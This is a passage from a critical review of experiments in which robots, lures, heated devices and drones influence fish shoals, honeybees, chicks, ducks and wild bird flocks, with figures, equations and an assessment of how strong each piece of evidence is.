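The size of the live group mattered more. The score fell from five fish to eight by a statistically significant amount in all three arrangements. The share of images can't explain this, because three images among five live fish scored 0.11, while four among eight, a fairly similar share, scored 0.07. For the diamond, the score multiplied by the number of live fish is 0.51, 0.60 and 0.56 in groups of three, five and eight, so its total pull may have been roughly fixed and divided among the fish. In the movement models, a fixed number of informed animals also turns a larger group more slowly, and here the shoal had less than two minutes before the target changed. But three group sizes are too few to establish that the total pull is fixed, and the groups of three came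 from a separate stock of fish.

Shibayama and Kawashima suggest that live fish attend more to one another as the group grows. The virtual fish also make no currents, which live fish can feel along their sides. The researchers' simulation couldn't have predicted the fall with group size, because it modeled the shoal as a single point.

Each condition had only four trials. The fish in the main experiment came from a stock of twelve, so any two groups of eight shared at least four fish. The steering did not weaken noticeably during a trial, unlike Robofish's influence on sticklebacks.

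### A robot as a test of simulated fish

If a policy depends on the simulated fish it trained with, its success with live fish tests the simulation. Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, used this test to compare four models of guppy behaviour. They trained a policy on each model, then used it to control a robotic lure with one live guppy at a time. The robot had to lead the fish back and forth between two goals in a tank one metre square, and it earned a reward whenever the fish, not the robot, entered the goal area. Each policy had 18 live trials of 15 minutes.

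The simplest simulated guppy always swam straight toward the robot. A second followed the zone rules of an early model by Couzin and colleagues. It behaved much like an uninformed animal in their later model, except that it aligned with nearer neighbours and approached more distant ones. A third moved according to forces that depended on distance, and the fourth was a neural network trained on recordings of real guppies.

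| Simulated guppy used in training | Goals per trial with the simulated guppy | Goals per trial with a live guppy | Gap between the two sets of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Zone rules | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

The gap in the last column is the average change, in goals per trial, needed to make the full set of simulated results match the live set. The zone model overestimated how well a robot could lead a guppy by a factor of seven. This comparison isn't a fair test of the zone rules in general, because Hocke and colleagues had not tuned them to guppies and Couzin and colleagues designed them for groups. But anyone who uses a rule of this kind straight from the literature to predict how many robots a shoal needs risks a similar error.

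The policy trained on the force model reached the most goals with live fish, although the force model was not the best model of the fish and exaggerated their response. In a simulated test with a motionless fish, this policy repeatedly went right up to the fish and spent more than half its time nearer to the fish than to the goal. The policy trained on the always-following guppy ignored the fish, drove to the goal and waited. It still reached more goals with live guppies than the policy trained on the zone rules, but the fish varied so much that 18 trials are hardly enough to rank those two. Hocke and colleagues report no trials without a robot, and a wandering guppy will sometimes enter a goal area by chance, so some of the goals with live fish may have been reached without the robot leading them.

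For the neural network, the simulated and live averages differ by only about one goal, so most of its gap of 7.8 comes from the difference in spread. The simulated guppies all behaved much alike, whereas some live guppies followed the robot closely for the whole trial and others kept their distance. All four models shared this fault, and none reproduced the long pauses of real guppies. The live fish also gradually lost interest, and their rate of goals fell by 2.6% a minute, or about 30% from the first minute to the last.

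These differences matter for predictions about minorities. If a model gives every animal the same moderate tendency to follow, a robot has a similar effect on each of them. In a real shoal, two keen fish might follow a robot immediately while the rest never follow it directly. The outcome would then depend on whether the others copy those two. Hocke and colleagues tested fish one at a time, so their results can't show whether that happens.

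### The biomimicry gap

Papaspyros, Theraulaz and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the biomimicry gap in biohybrid robot-fish pairs*, use "biomimicry gap" for the combined effect of a model that doesn't capture all of a fish's behaviour, a robot that can't move exactly as the model specifies, and a lure that doesn't look quite like a real fish. They compared about 11 hours of real tetra pairs with 16 hours of simulated pairs and 11 hours in which one tetra swam with a robot. A neural network trained on real pairs controlled both the simulated fish and the robot.

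They scored the difference between two sets of behaviour from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), averaged over speed, spacing, alignment and three other quantities. Two halves of the data on real pairs differed by 0.10, about the lowest score to expect. Simulated pairs differed from real ones by 0.13, and robot-fish pairs by 0.20.

So the model behaved nearly as much like real fish as real fish behaved like one another, but the robot's behavior was less similar. Alignment worsened the most. Two tetras swam at an average angle of 27° to each other, simulated pairs at 38°, and a tetra and the robot at 59°. The fish still followed the robot more often than the robot followed the fish. A later version of the model, trained in the same tank and lighting as the experiments, came within 0.08 of real pairs in simulation, but Papaspyros and colleagues had already finished the robot trials.

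A theory that counts each robot as one fish leaves out this loss, just as setting $\beta$ to 1 probably overstated how well one robot kept a cockroach in place. The figures for pairs don't measure how much less a robot counts in a larger shoal, where the fish have real companions to compare it with.

### Many rules, the same shoal

Researchers usually check movement models against the behaviour of whole groups, such as how compact or aligned they are. Quite different individual rules can produce the same group behaviour, so a good match doesn't prove that the animals use the rules in the model. *Positional choice and robust collective behavior in fish schools* (Grigoryan, Romano and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the rules on a single animal. The data came from an experiment in which one neon tetra swam with four robotic fish that moved round a tank in a fixed formation and never responded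 to it. For 20 minutes, the experimenters recorded how long the fish spent in front of the robots, behind them, in the middle or on either side. They tested 20 fish this way, and another 20 with a robotic predator nearby.

Grigoryan and colleagues then replaced the live fish with simulated ones that followed the standard rules of attraction, alignment and repulsion. They tried 100,000 random combinations of settings for each version of the rules, of which between 41 and 182 (under 0.2%) matched the live fish. Without the predator, most of the matching combinations produced a fish that never swam in front, whereas the live fish spent about 8% of their time there. Small changes to a good combination usually ruined the match. In one case, slightly different settings, including a speed of 8.6 instead of 9.6 mm per second, made the error nine times as large.

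Real animals aren't tuned that finely, so this is good evidence that something is missing from the rules. Grigoryan and colleagues propose that a fish also picks a position in the group, goes there, stays for a while and then picks another. With this addition, about 15% of combinations matched, and small changes did little harm. However, they drew the simulated fish's choices from the times that the live fish spent in each position. The model had much of the answer built in, so its success is weak evidence that fish choose positions this way. Part of the fragility may also come from the simulated fish's constant speed, because a fish that is slightly too slow can't speed up to rejoin the robots.

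In simulations of 100 fish, the rules with and without position-seeking produced similar transitions from a disordered swarm to a group swimming in parallel. The old rules can therefore reproduce group behaviour even if they misdescribe individuals. This is a problem for predictions about minorities, which depend on how an individual responds when one or two of its neighbours behave differently from the rest. Broader predictions may still hold, such as the prediction that informed animals can guide a group of uninformed ones, which experiments with live golden shiners support. But predicting a specific threshold for a particular species requires a rule that has been tested on individuals.

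Another open question is how many neighbours a fish responds to. *Computational and robotic modeling reveal parsimonious combinations of interactions between individuals* (Lei, Escobedo and colleagues, 2020) compared groups of five tetras with simulations in which each fish responded to one, two or more of the others. The simulated groups nearly matched the real ones when each fish responded only to the neighbour with the strongest effect on its heading at that moment, and responding to two neighbours gave a better match. When each fish responded only to its nearest neighbour, the group broke apart. With two neighbours, it made no overall difference in simulation whether they were the nearest or the most influential. In groups of five wheeled robots running the same model, however, responding to the two most influential neighbours matched the fish clearly better.

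If this holds for mixed groups, a robot's share of the group doesn't reliably predict its influence. A fish that responds equally to four neighbours, one of them a robot, gives the robot a quarter of the weight. A fish that responds to only one neighbour gives the robot either all the weight or none, depending on the robot's distance, angle and heading. A robot's placement could therefore give it much more influence than its share of the group, or none. An agent that trains on a shoal modelled as a single point can't learn where to place itself among the fish, because the model has no individual fish.

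## Bees steered by dancing robots and heated devices

A fish influences its shoal by where it swims, so a robotic lure has to keep up with the fish. A machine can influence honeybees in two other ways. A forager that has found food directs her nestmates to it by dancing in the hive, so a robot that copies the dance could send bees to a field the robot has never visited. Newly hatched bees can't fly yet and gather where it is warm, so a heated device in the floor can attract them without resembling a bee.

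### A brass bee that dances

A forager bee returning from a good food source more than about 100 metres away runs a short distance across the comb, wagging her body from side to side. She circles back to the start and runs again. The comb hangs vertically in the dark, and the angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun. If she runs 40° to the right of vertical, the food lies 40° to the right of the sun. The longer the run lasts, the farther away the food is. Other bees follow close behind her, turn when she turns, and may fly out to look for the food.

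Researchers had been building mechanical dancers since the 1950s. Bees took great interest in them but did not fly out. *How honeybees perceive communication dances, studied by means of a mechanical model* (Michelsen, Andersen and colleagues, 1992) described one that did recruit bees. It had a brass body 13 mm long, coated in beeswax, and a piece of razor blade that vibrated like a wing. A plotter moved it through the dance, and a computer corrected its angle every three minutes as the sun moved. After every ten circuits, the model stopped to offer a drop of scented sugar water. It had to spend 12 hours in the hive beforehand to take on the colony's smell, or the bees were liable to attack it.

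To test whether bees could read a direction from the model, Michelsen and colleagues set out eight scented baits in a ring, 370 metres from the hive and 45° apart. An observer at each bait counted the bees that came. If the dance had only prompted the bees to look for the scent, about one in eight should have come to each bait. In two sessions with a normal dance, 22 and 33 bees arrived, about 80% of them in the signalled direction. The wind was the same on both days, but the signalled direction differed by 90°, and the bees' search shifted with the signal.

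The model conveyed distance less well. With baits in a line from 100 to 1,500 metres out, 20% and 36% of the bees in two sessions searched at 1,000 metres or beyond when the model signalled 1,500 metres, compared with 4% and 7% when it signalled 250 metres. Most bees searched near the hive either way, whereas most recruits of live dancers fly roughly the right distance. Michelsen and colleagues suspected that the model's wing was the cause. It always vibrated at 280 Hz, which may have signalled a nearby source, whereas live dancers vibrate their wings at about 315 Hz for a source 50 metres away and 207 Hz for one at 1,600 metres.

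A machine can also perform dances that no bee would. In one such dance, the wagging run pointed one way and the rest of the dance pointed the opposite way. About half the bees went where the wagging run pointed, and fewer than a tenth went the other way. Excitement or smell can't easily explain that difference, so it is good evidence that the bees were reading direction from the wagging run.

### Eight flights on radar

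Michelsen's team didn't film the bees that followed the robot or track their flights. Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, argue that this leaves it unclear how the recruits got their information and whether scent guided them to the baits. Scent alone can't explain why bees preferred one of eight similar baits, but it may have helped them find the bait once they were nearby. According to *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, bees recruited by live dancers probably also use scents, other bees and knowledge of the landscape, which makes it hard to say how accurate the dance is by itself.

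In 2011, Landgraf and colleagues put their own dancing robot, RoboBee, into a hive of 3,000 to 4,000 bees for 13 days. RoboBee was a piece of sponge wrapped in plastic foil, with a vibrating plastic wing and a tube for sugar water. The researchers first trained bees to visit two feeders, A and B, each 200 metres from the hive, and tagged 193 of them. They then removed the feeders and had RoboBee signal either the feeder site that had not been the last to offer food, or a third site, C, which had never had food.

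Landgraf and colleagues counted a bee as following RoboBee's dance if she stayed with it for at least three wagging runs in a row. This happened 80 times, on eight of the 13 days, with 29 of them on a single day. Most followers had no tag, so nobody knows how many different bees took part. Followers stayed for 7.2 runs on average, compared with 5.5 for followers of live dancers. They think this may be because RoboBee's followers had little competition. Two bees followed it at once only twice, whereas a live dancer often has many followers jostling for position.

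Six of the followers had tags, and the team tracked four of these with radar, over eight flights.

| Bee | Wagging runs followed before the flight | Site signalled | Where she flew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 31 | B, new to her | To B, then to A |
| 71 | 47 | C, new to her | Between B and C at first, then to B |
| 18, first flight | A few, with little interest | A | To B |
| 18, second flight | 14 | A | To A |
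| 18, third flight | 29 | B | To B, then to A |
| 47, three flights | Three or none | B or C | To A each time |

Bees made four of these flights after following the dance with real interest. Three went to the signalled site, and the fourth set off in a direction roughly between the signalled site and a familiar one. The other four flights went to familiar sites that RoboBee was not signalling. This pattern is encouraging, but bee 18, who knew both feeders, made two of the three successful flights. She flew to B, then A, then B, as a bee checking each in turn might do without any dance. Only bee 62 reached a signalled site where she had not fed before. Landgraf and colleagues call their evidence "anecdotal in numbers", which seems right. The main evidence that bees can get a direction from a machine still comes from the 1992 experiments.

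### Why a dancing robot recruits so few

Live dancers recruited five to ten times as many bees as the brass model. If the model's two direction sessions lasted the usual three hours, it sent out seven to eleven bees an hour that the observers could count. RoboBee had no followers on five of its 13 days. Some bees climbed onto it and held on, which Landgraf and colleagues took as a sign of aversion.

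They suspect that the materials smelled wrong and that RoboBee lacked some cues, such as heat. A live dancer's thorax is above 40°C, five or six degrees warmer than most other bees in the hive. But heating the robot may not be a simple fix, because when Michelsen and colleagues built heating elements into a model, the bees attacked it heavily whenever it went above 34°C. Kinship may also matter. A queen mates with several males, and in colonies with only a few fathers, workers strongly prefer to follow dancers that share their own father, which a robot cannot do.

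The experimenters also limited how much effect the robots could have. A recruit that finds food normally comes home and dances herself, so a single dancer can set off a chain of recruitment. Michelsen and colleagues put no food at the baits so that returning bees would not dance, and Landgraf and colleagues offered no sugar in the field during their tests. Otherwise, they couldn't have known whether a bee had learned the site from the robot or from another bee. But withholding food also removed the positive feedback through which one robot might steer a colony of thousands. These experiments therefore measured only how many bees a robot can recruit directly, which was a handful.

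### Devices that respond to the bees around them

Schmickl and colleagues worked with bees less than 24 hours old, which can't yet fly, sting or heat themselves with their wing muscles. Bees this young wander more or less at random, stop when they bump into one another, and rest longer where it is warmer, preferring about 36°C. The team put the bees in a walled arena with a beeswax floor, under light that bees can't see. Fixed devices projected through the floor. Each had six infrared sensors that detected bees within about two centimetres, and could heat, cool, vibrate and blow air.

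In the main experiment, 12 bees had two devices to gather around. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and the team did 14 runs with each of three programmes. Under positive feedback, the device with more bees nearby became warmer and the other cooler, within a range of 28 to 36°C. Under negative feedback, the busier device cooled and the quieter one warmed. In the control runs, both stayed at 28°C. By the last five minutes, positive feedback had produced strong majorities on one side, and negative feedback had kept clusters from building up. The control runs fell in between and varied more.

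The model that Schmickl and colleagues fitted to these bees helps to show why. Let $B_L$ and $B_R$ be the numbers of bees on the left and right, and $\tau_L$ and $\tau_R$ the average times a bee rests there. Leaving out random noise, the number on the right changes at the rate

$$\frac{dB_R}{dt} = \alpha\left(\frac{B_L}{\tau_L} - \frac{B_R}{\tau_R}\right) + \beta B_L B_R\left(\frac{1}{\tau_L} - \frac{1}{\tau_R}\right)$$

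where $\alpha$ is how readily bees settle on their own and $\beta$ how readily they settle after meeting others. The resting time is one second at 28°C and rises by three seconds for every degree, to 25 seconds at 36°C.

Suppose there are seven bees on the right and five on the left. If both sides are at 28°C, the second part is zero, because meetings move as many bees left as right. The first part is $-2\alpha$, so the right side's lead shrinks. If the device on the right warms its side to 30°C, bees there rest for seven seconds instead of one. The two parts become $4\alpha$ and $30\beta$, and the lead grows. If the left side warms to 30°C instead, both parts are negative and the lead disappears quickly.

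In this model, the bees' attraction to one another can't sustain a majority without help, for the same reason that cockroaches with $\eta = 1$ split evenly. The devices supply the missing steepness by making a side more attractive the more bees it has. Real bees at a constant 28°C did gather on one side to some degree. In the model, this comes from random fluctuations. Some of the gathering also comes from how it was measured. Schmickl and colleagues report the number of bees on the fuller side, which would average about 7.4 out of 12 even if the bees ignored one another.

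The devices in this experiment steered the bees by changing how strongly they agreed on a side, but chance decided which side they gathered on. Other experiments in the series steered bees towards a particular place. With one device at 36°C and the other at 32°C, groups of 15 gathered mainly at the warmer one. After 13 to 15 minutes, the warmer device began to blow air, and over the rest of the 20-minute run the bees dispersed and gathered around the cooler one. In another experiment, with groups of 12 and 17 repetitions, a device that vibrated for three minutes drew more bees than the still ones, because vibration makes bees slow down or stop. The model matches this result too, but Schmickl and colleagues chose its vibration setting to fit the data, so the match isn't an independent test.

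### Steering without membership

The scented cockroach robots worked because the insects treated them as company. But bees respond to a heated device as a warm place, much like the part of the hive where the young develop, and the results can be explained without assuming that they mistake it for another bee. In the model, the device never counts as a member of either cluster and only changes how long the bees rest.

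Bees and devices still influence each other, but much of this influence passes from one bee to another through the devices. A one-sided cluster doesn't prove social influence here either. In the model, bees that ignored one another would still split 25 to 1 between 36°C and 28°C, because they rest 25 times as long on the warm side.

As with a lamp over a shelter, we can learn little from the ratio of two devices to 12 bees about how few artificial agents are enough. A heated device also can't follow the group to the other option, as the cockroach robots sometimes did, or lose the group by moving at the wrong speed. But it works only as long as the animals want heat. Older bees can heat themselves, so results with day-old bees may not apply to them.

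A larger floor needs more devices, which then have to coordinate where to heat. *A robotic system for researching social integration in honeybees* (Griparić, Haus and colleagues, 2017) describes an arena up to 85 cm across with as many as 16 devices and no central computer. Each device counts the bees it senses, then repeatedly exchanges estimates with its neighbours and adjusts its own towards theirs until all the devices agree on which one has the most bees. That one warms to 36°C, and the rest set their temperatures by the warmest device next to them, so the floor gets warmer towards the largest cluster. Griparić and colleagues report that the bees then gathered around the warmest device.

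### A link between bees and fish

Devices that can sense a group's choice and reinforce it can also reinforce a choice made by another group. Bonnet, Mills and colleagues (2019), in *Robots mediating interactions between animals for interspecies collective behaviors*, connected young bees in Graz, Austria, to zebrafish in Lausanne, Switzerland, about 700 km away. The bees chose between two heated devices, and the fish chose which way to swim round a ring-shaped tank. The journalist Akst reports in The Scientist that the robots reinforced each group's choice in 30-minute trials. The bee devices grew warmer as more bees gathered, and the robotic fish swam with the majority.

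According to a summary on the engineering site element14, the fish robot counted bees gathering at one device as extra fish swimming in one direction, and the bee devices counted fish swimming that way as extra bees at that device. The link between the cities therefore carried a tally of a two-way choice. The researchers decided which device stood for which direction. The animals sensed the link only as a warmer floor for the bees and a turning lure for the fish.

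*Robots enable bees and fish to talk to each other*, an announcement from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a chaotic start, but after 25 minutes all the fish were swimming counterclockwise and all the bees were around one device. The announcement describes only this one coordinated ending and doesn't include how often the groups agreed. The rate matters because two unlinked groups that each settled on one of two options at random would match half the time.

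Both groups also behaved differently from usual, which is a more telling sign of influence. EPFL quotes Frank Bonnet as saying that the bees became more restless and less inclined to cluster, while the fish grouped together more. One might expect this if a group that changes direction often exchanges signals with a steadier one. Zebrafish shoals in such a ring reverse often, whereas a warm floor takes time to heat and cool. The fish's reversals would keep weakening the heat under a growing cluster of bees, and the bees' slower choices would help hold the robotic fish to one direction. If this explanation is right, each group steered the other, and neither robot promoted an outcome of its own.

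### Inside working hives

A group of twelve one-day-old bees on a wax floor is very different from a colony with a queen, brood and foragers. Schmickl and colleagues also tried their three stimuli in observation hives whose bees flew out to forage as usual. Vibrating and heating elements were embedded in the comb, and a pipe brought in the air.

| Stimulus | Duration | What changed |
|---|---|---|
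| Air blown through a 4 mm pipe | 10 seconds | Bees left the spot for a while |
| Vibration at 1,000 Hz | 10 seconds | Bees on the comb moved much less |
| Heating at 2 watts per comb | 6 months | Bees and brood were mostly on the heated side |

The heating result is the most important of these, because the position of the brood affects the whole colony for weeks. Without heating, the bees and the sealed brood cells covered the entire comb, but with heating on the left, both were mostly on the left. However, the evidence comes from photographs taken at different times. Those of the brood are from day 150 without heat and day 60 with it, and those of the bees are from day 0 without heat and day 150 with it. A colony reorganises its nest over the seasons, so the heater may not explain all of the difference.

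The air stimulus may also have been unnaturally strong. Schmickl and colleagues aim to use only stimuli of natural strength, but their stated flow of 900 to 950 cubic centimetres a second through a 4 mm pipe would leave the pipe at more than 70 metres a second. If those figures are correct, the bees are very unlikely to have met such a strong jet in an ordinary hive, and their retreat from it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a subtle cue.

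They suggest that such stimuli could also interrupt dances, keep the queen from laying in certain places or increase pollination flights. They did not show any of these effects themselves, but they cite earlier work in which playing dance recordings in a hive reduced the recruitment of foragers and artificial vibrations suppressed flights. Disrupting the dance may therefore be easier for a machine than performing it well.

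In 2023, Rafael Barmak and colleagues, including Schmickl, reported a robotic honeycomb that could both monitor and steer bees. They built an array of temperature sensors and heaters into a hive of about 4,000 bees and kept it there for several months. In winter, honeybees huddle in a cluster to keep one another warm. The sensors recorded how heat was distributed in the cluster and how it shifted. Sensing alone changed nothing in the colony, but the cluster rearranged itself in response to the heaters. The system could also adjust the heat based on the sensor readings without an operator. When one colony could no longer keep itself warm, the team used the heaters as life support.

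This extends heat-based steering from a dozen newly hatched bees to thousands of adults, which can produce their own heat. But the evidence is only that heaters can move a winter cluster across the comb, which is a smaller change than altering where a colony forages or how fast it grows. Schmickl and Romano wrote in a 2024 overview that subtly influencing some of the animals is often enough to change the whole group. The heated comb only weakly supports this claim because its heaters can act directly on every bee near them.

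A robot that worked on the queen would be a better test, because her position and egg-laying affect all the other bees. *A Minimally Invasive Approach Towards "Ecosystem Hacking" With Honeybees* describes a design with eight small arms, each ending in an artificial worker. A camera would track the queen and keep the arms centred on her while the artificial workers cleaned and fed her, as real attendants do. By luring her to chosen parts of the comb, the robot could change where her scent spreads, and so change the behaviour of bees that never come near the machine. The luring is still only a plan. In 2024, a team including Schmickl presented a robot that followed a queen around the clock for 30 days and recorded her contacts with workers, but it only observed her.

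## Leading and herding birds and other flocks

A newly hatched chick follows its mother and runs from a hawk, so a robot can move birds by imitating either one. Robots that imitate the mother have worked with captive chicks, as long as the chicks meet them early enough. Robots that imitate a predator can move wild flocks that have never encountered them, but the birds may get used to them, and frightening the birds may harm them.

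### A robot for a mother

Within roughly a day of hatching, a chick learns to treat a conspicuous moving object as its parent, a process called imprinting. *Designing a socially integrated mobile robot for ethological research* (Gribovskiy, Halloy and colleagues, 2018) describes imprinting chicks on PoulBot, a cylindrical robot on tracks, about 19 cm wide and 33 cm tall, that beeps and displays coloured patterns. Each chick sat in its own compartment behind clear plastic while the robot drove back and forth 10 cm away. Every chick had three one-hour sessions, and one robot could imprint ten chicks at a time.

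The researchers then put each chick alone in an arena three metres square with the wandering robot. Of 212 chicks, 126 (59%) stayed close to the robot and followed it. Gribovskiy, Mondada and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Analysis of Behavioural Variability and Filial Imprinting of Chicks*, used a computer program to sort 205 chicks by how fast they moved and how far they kept from the robot over an hour. It classed 55% as followers, 36% as indifferent and 9% as avoiders, which ran along the walls. Only a little over half of the chicks therefore fit the description in Horizons' *Only connect* (2019), "fully fixated on the robot hen". Some of the chicks classed as indifferent hardly moved, and may have been frightened by being in a strange place.

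The timing of animals' first contact with a robot can matter as much as the robot's share of the group. In *Animal-to-robot social attachment*, pairs of quail chicks each lived continuously with one mobile robot. Some chicks met the robot on their first day, before any other chick. The rest met another chick first and the robot a day later. The robot made up a third of the group in both cases, but the chicks that met it first matched its daily rhythm of feeding and resting more closely. They also gave many distress calls when the experimenters separated them from it, even with another chick present. Chicks that had met another chick first gave distress calls only when they were separated from that chick.

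Other birds respond to a robot without such training. Science News' *To study turkey instincts, consider robot turkeys* reports that live chicks of the Australian brush turkey spent most of their time with a robot chick that pecked. This preference is inborn, so a robot that pecks doesn't have to be present on a chick's first day. But a preference for a companion's movements is weaker evidence of leadership than following a robot around an arena.

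### Whether followers bring the others

Only about half of the chicks follow PoulBot when they are alone, so the robot can lead a whole brood only if the followers bring the others along. Gribovskiy's team ran 60 trials with 30 groups of chicks that had gone through imprinting sessions and 20 trials with six groups that had not. The imprinted groups travelled around the arena after the robot, while the others stayed near the walls and moved little. The average distance from the robot to the centre of the group differed between the two conditions by far more than chance would explain, even allowing for the repeated use of the same groups.

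This shows that imprinting made the groups follow, but not that one chick drew another along. After imprinting, the researchers randomly assigned chicks to groups of six. Based on the proportions of each type in the individual tests, an average group would contain about three followers and two indifferent chicks, and roughly two groups in five would contain at least one avoider. About 3% of groups would consist entirely of followers. If the followers went with the robot and the rest stayed by the wall, the centre of the group would still move more than halfway towards the robot. The measure can't distinguish that from a group that travels together.

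A better test would compare how closely an indifferent chick stays to the robot when it is alone and when it is with imprinted companions. The team had tested its chicks in both settings, but neither paper reports this comparison. Nautilus reported that the researchers were still analysing how a group behaves when only some of its members are strongly attached. Gribovskiy and colleagues also programmed the robot to bring chicks to a chosen place by waiting for stragglers or going back for them, much as the zebrafish leader did, but they don't report how well these strategies worked.

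The chick experiments provide good evidence that a bird will accept a machine as a leader, but almost none about how many leaders a flock needs.

### A robot sheepdog for ducks

In the 1990s, engineers in Britain built a robot called Rover to drive flocks of ducks from behind. *Robot Control of Animal Flocks*, by Vaughan, Sumpter and colleagues, describes a wheeled vehicle with a soft bumper and a top speed of about four metres per second, twice that of a duck. The engineers chose ducks because shepherds use them to train young dogs and because a flock fits indoors. Nautilus notes that Rover, which did not pass for a duck, probably worked simply by scaring the birds.

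A camera above the arena found the centre of the flock, and a computer steered Rover by the rule

$$\vec{r} = K_1\, d\, \hat{f} - K_2\, \hat{g}$$

where $d$ is the flock's distance from the goal, $\hat{f}$ is an arrow of length one from the robot towards the flock, and $\hat{g}$ is an arrow of length one from the robot towards the goal. The first term sends Rover towards the flock, and the second pushes it away from the goal, so it tends to end up behind the flock. There both arrows point the same way, and Rover moves forward with strength $K_1 d - K_2$. Suppose the two constants are equal when $d$ is in metres. With the ducks three metres from the goal, Rover advances. Once they are within a metre of it, Rover backs off, and the ducks can settle.

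The score was the flock's average distance from a goal on the edge of a round arena seven metres across, measured over three minutes, including the time Rover took to fetch the birds. Three flocks of 12 ducks had three trials each and averaged 2.27 metres. Under an earlier rule, in which Rover's pull towards the flock did not weaken as the ducks neared the goal, the average was 2.65 metres and the ducks kept overshooting. In Vaughan, Sumpter and colleagues (1999), *Experiments in automatic flock control*, a single flock averaged 1.67 metres over seven trials. Neither paper reports a score without a robot, but a flock that settled at random would average about four metres from the goal.

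The evidence that Rover moved the ducks is therefore good, although the trials were few. The best setting for $K_1$ differed from flock to flock and from day to day. Rover had no information about where individual ducks were. It could steer using only the position of the flock's centre because the ducks kept themselves together, which is some evidence that they were responding to one another as well as to the robot. In 2018, *Robot Collection and Transport of Objects* still reported no other published robot known to have herded free-living animals.

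### Collecting and driving

Rover's rule treats the flock as one object, so it has no way to deal with a bird that wanders off. *Solving the shepherding problem*, the 2014 model of a sheepdog, handles strays by alternating between two jobs:

1. The dog checks whether the group is compact enough to move.
2. If it isn't, the dog goes to a spot just beyond the animal farthest from the group, so that the animal runs back towards the others as it flees. This is collecting.
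3. If the group is compact, the dog goes to a spot behind it, on the opposite side from the target, and pushes. This is driving.
4. The dog then checks again, and returns to collecting whenever an animal strays too far.

The simulated animals make this easier than it sounds. Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026), in *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, use the same animals and give the settings. An animal near the dog moves in the direction

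$$\vec{H} = 0.5\,\hat{h} + 1.5\,\hat{c} + 2\,\hat{a} + \hat{s}$$

where each term is an arrow of length one. The arrow $\hat{h}$ is its current heading, $\hat{c}$ points towards the centre of its nearest neighbours, $\hat{a}$ points away from any animal that is too close, and $\hat{s}$ points away from the dog. Suppose the dog is to the south, the neighbours are to the east and nobody is too close. Leaving aside its current heading, the animal goes about 34 degrees north of due east. It runs more towards its companions than away from the dog, because the pull of company has one and a half times the weight of the threat.

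Whether large groups are harder to herd than small ones depends on what limits the herder. The news report *Sheepdog Trials Provide Inspiration for a New Autonomous Robotic Swarm Algorithm* describes how Saad Bhamla's team analyzed footage of professional trials and found that dogs control larger groups of sheep more easily than smaller ones. Sheep in a larger group can feel protected in the middle. The opposite seems to be true when drones herd wild birds.

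### One predator and a whole flock

Every bird near enough to notice a predator moves away from it, as sheep do from a dog, and the birds farther off keep up with their neighbours. Unlike a robotic cockroach or fish, the predator takes no part in the group's choice, so it needs no quorum and the flock can't outvote it.

The machine can, however, create a minority inside the flock by alarming only the nearest birds, which then have to turn the rest, much as informed animals do in the movement models. *Robotic Herding of a Flock of Birds Using an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (Paranjape, Chung and colleagues, 2018) analyses this effect for a drone that keeps birds away from an airport. In a small flock, the drone affects every bird, so its influence doesn't depend on the flock's size. In a large flock, it affects a fixed number of birds at the edge, so its influence on the flock as a whole is inversely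 proportional to the flock's size.

Their formula for the distance at which the drone must start is

$$D = R \cot\theta \left(1 + \frac{\tau_f}{\tau_e}\right)$$

where $R$ is how far to one side the flock has to move, $\theta$ is how sharply it turns while the drone presses it, $\tau_e$ is how long the drone presses, and $\tau_f$ is how long it then takes to fly to its next position. The drone works in bursts from several positions, because constant pressure at one point dents the flock and may break it up. Between bursts, the birds return to their original course. If $R$ is 500 metres, the turn is 30 degrees and the two times are equal, the drone has to start about 1.7 km ahead. If the flock is large and doubles in size, the turn falls to about 15 degrees and the distance rises to 3.7 km.

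One drone can in principle divert a flock of any size, but it needs more room as the flock grows. Imperial College London's *‘Sheepdog robot’ herds birds away from flight paths* reports that the team found larger flocks harder to herd, and suggests using several drones.

The team flew a drone near wild egrets returning to their nests in Daejeon, South Korea, while a second drone filmed from above. When the first drone approached but stayed about 30 metres away, the birds turned to one side. Their recorded speeds along the two axes imply a turn of about 30 degrees, which the drone caused by moving only a few metres. When it came in faster and closer, within roughly 10 metres, the egrets dropped steeply and carried on towards their destination. A threat that comes too close can therefore frighten a flock without steering it where the operator wants.

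These are detailed accounts of two encounters, which the team used to estimate how far away birds react. They do not establish a success rate. Caltech Magazine's *Birds of a Feather* says that one drone kept a flock of dozens of birds out of a designated airspace. The paper, however, presents the flights only as demonstrations of parts of the method, and demonstrates the complete method in simulation.

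### An artificial falcon over farmland

In *Deterrence of birds with an artificial predator, the RobotFalcon*, Storms, Carere and colleagues (2022) tested a more convincing predator on more flocks. The RobotFalcon is shaped and coloured like a peregrine falcon, with a 70 cm wingspan and two propellers. A human pilot steers it using an onboard camera. On 34 days in 2019, the team used it to chase crows and their relatives (corvids), gulls, starlings and lapwings from fields around Workum in the Netherlands. They randomly assigned flocks to the RobotFalcon or an ordinary drone, and watched some flocks for ten minutes without disturbing them.

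| Treatment | Flocks | Fields clear after five minutes | Time until half the fields were clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobotFalcon | 54 | 100% | 70 seconds |
| Ordinary drone | 56 | 80% | 100 seconds |
| No disturbance | 26 | 15% | – |

The drone shows how much a flying machine can do without looking like a predator. It mostly worked, but the birds landed again an average of 2.6 times per chase, compared with 0.2 times for the RobotFalcon. The two machines differed in size, shape and colour, so the trials can't show which feature made the RobotFalcon more frightening.

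Storms and colleagues also compared how long the birds stayed away after RobotFalcon flights with how long birds stayed away after being scared off at Leeuwarden, a military airbase, using its records from 2001 to 2016. They did not fly the RobotFalcon there. The table gives the median times for the RobotFalcon and for recorded distress calls, the airbase's best method overall.

| Birds | After the RobotFalcon | After distress calls |
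|---|---|---|
| Starlings | 4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Lapwings | 4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Gulls | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Corvids | About 1 hour | About 1 hour |

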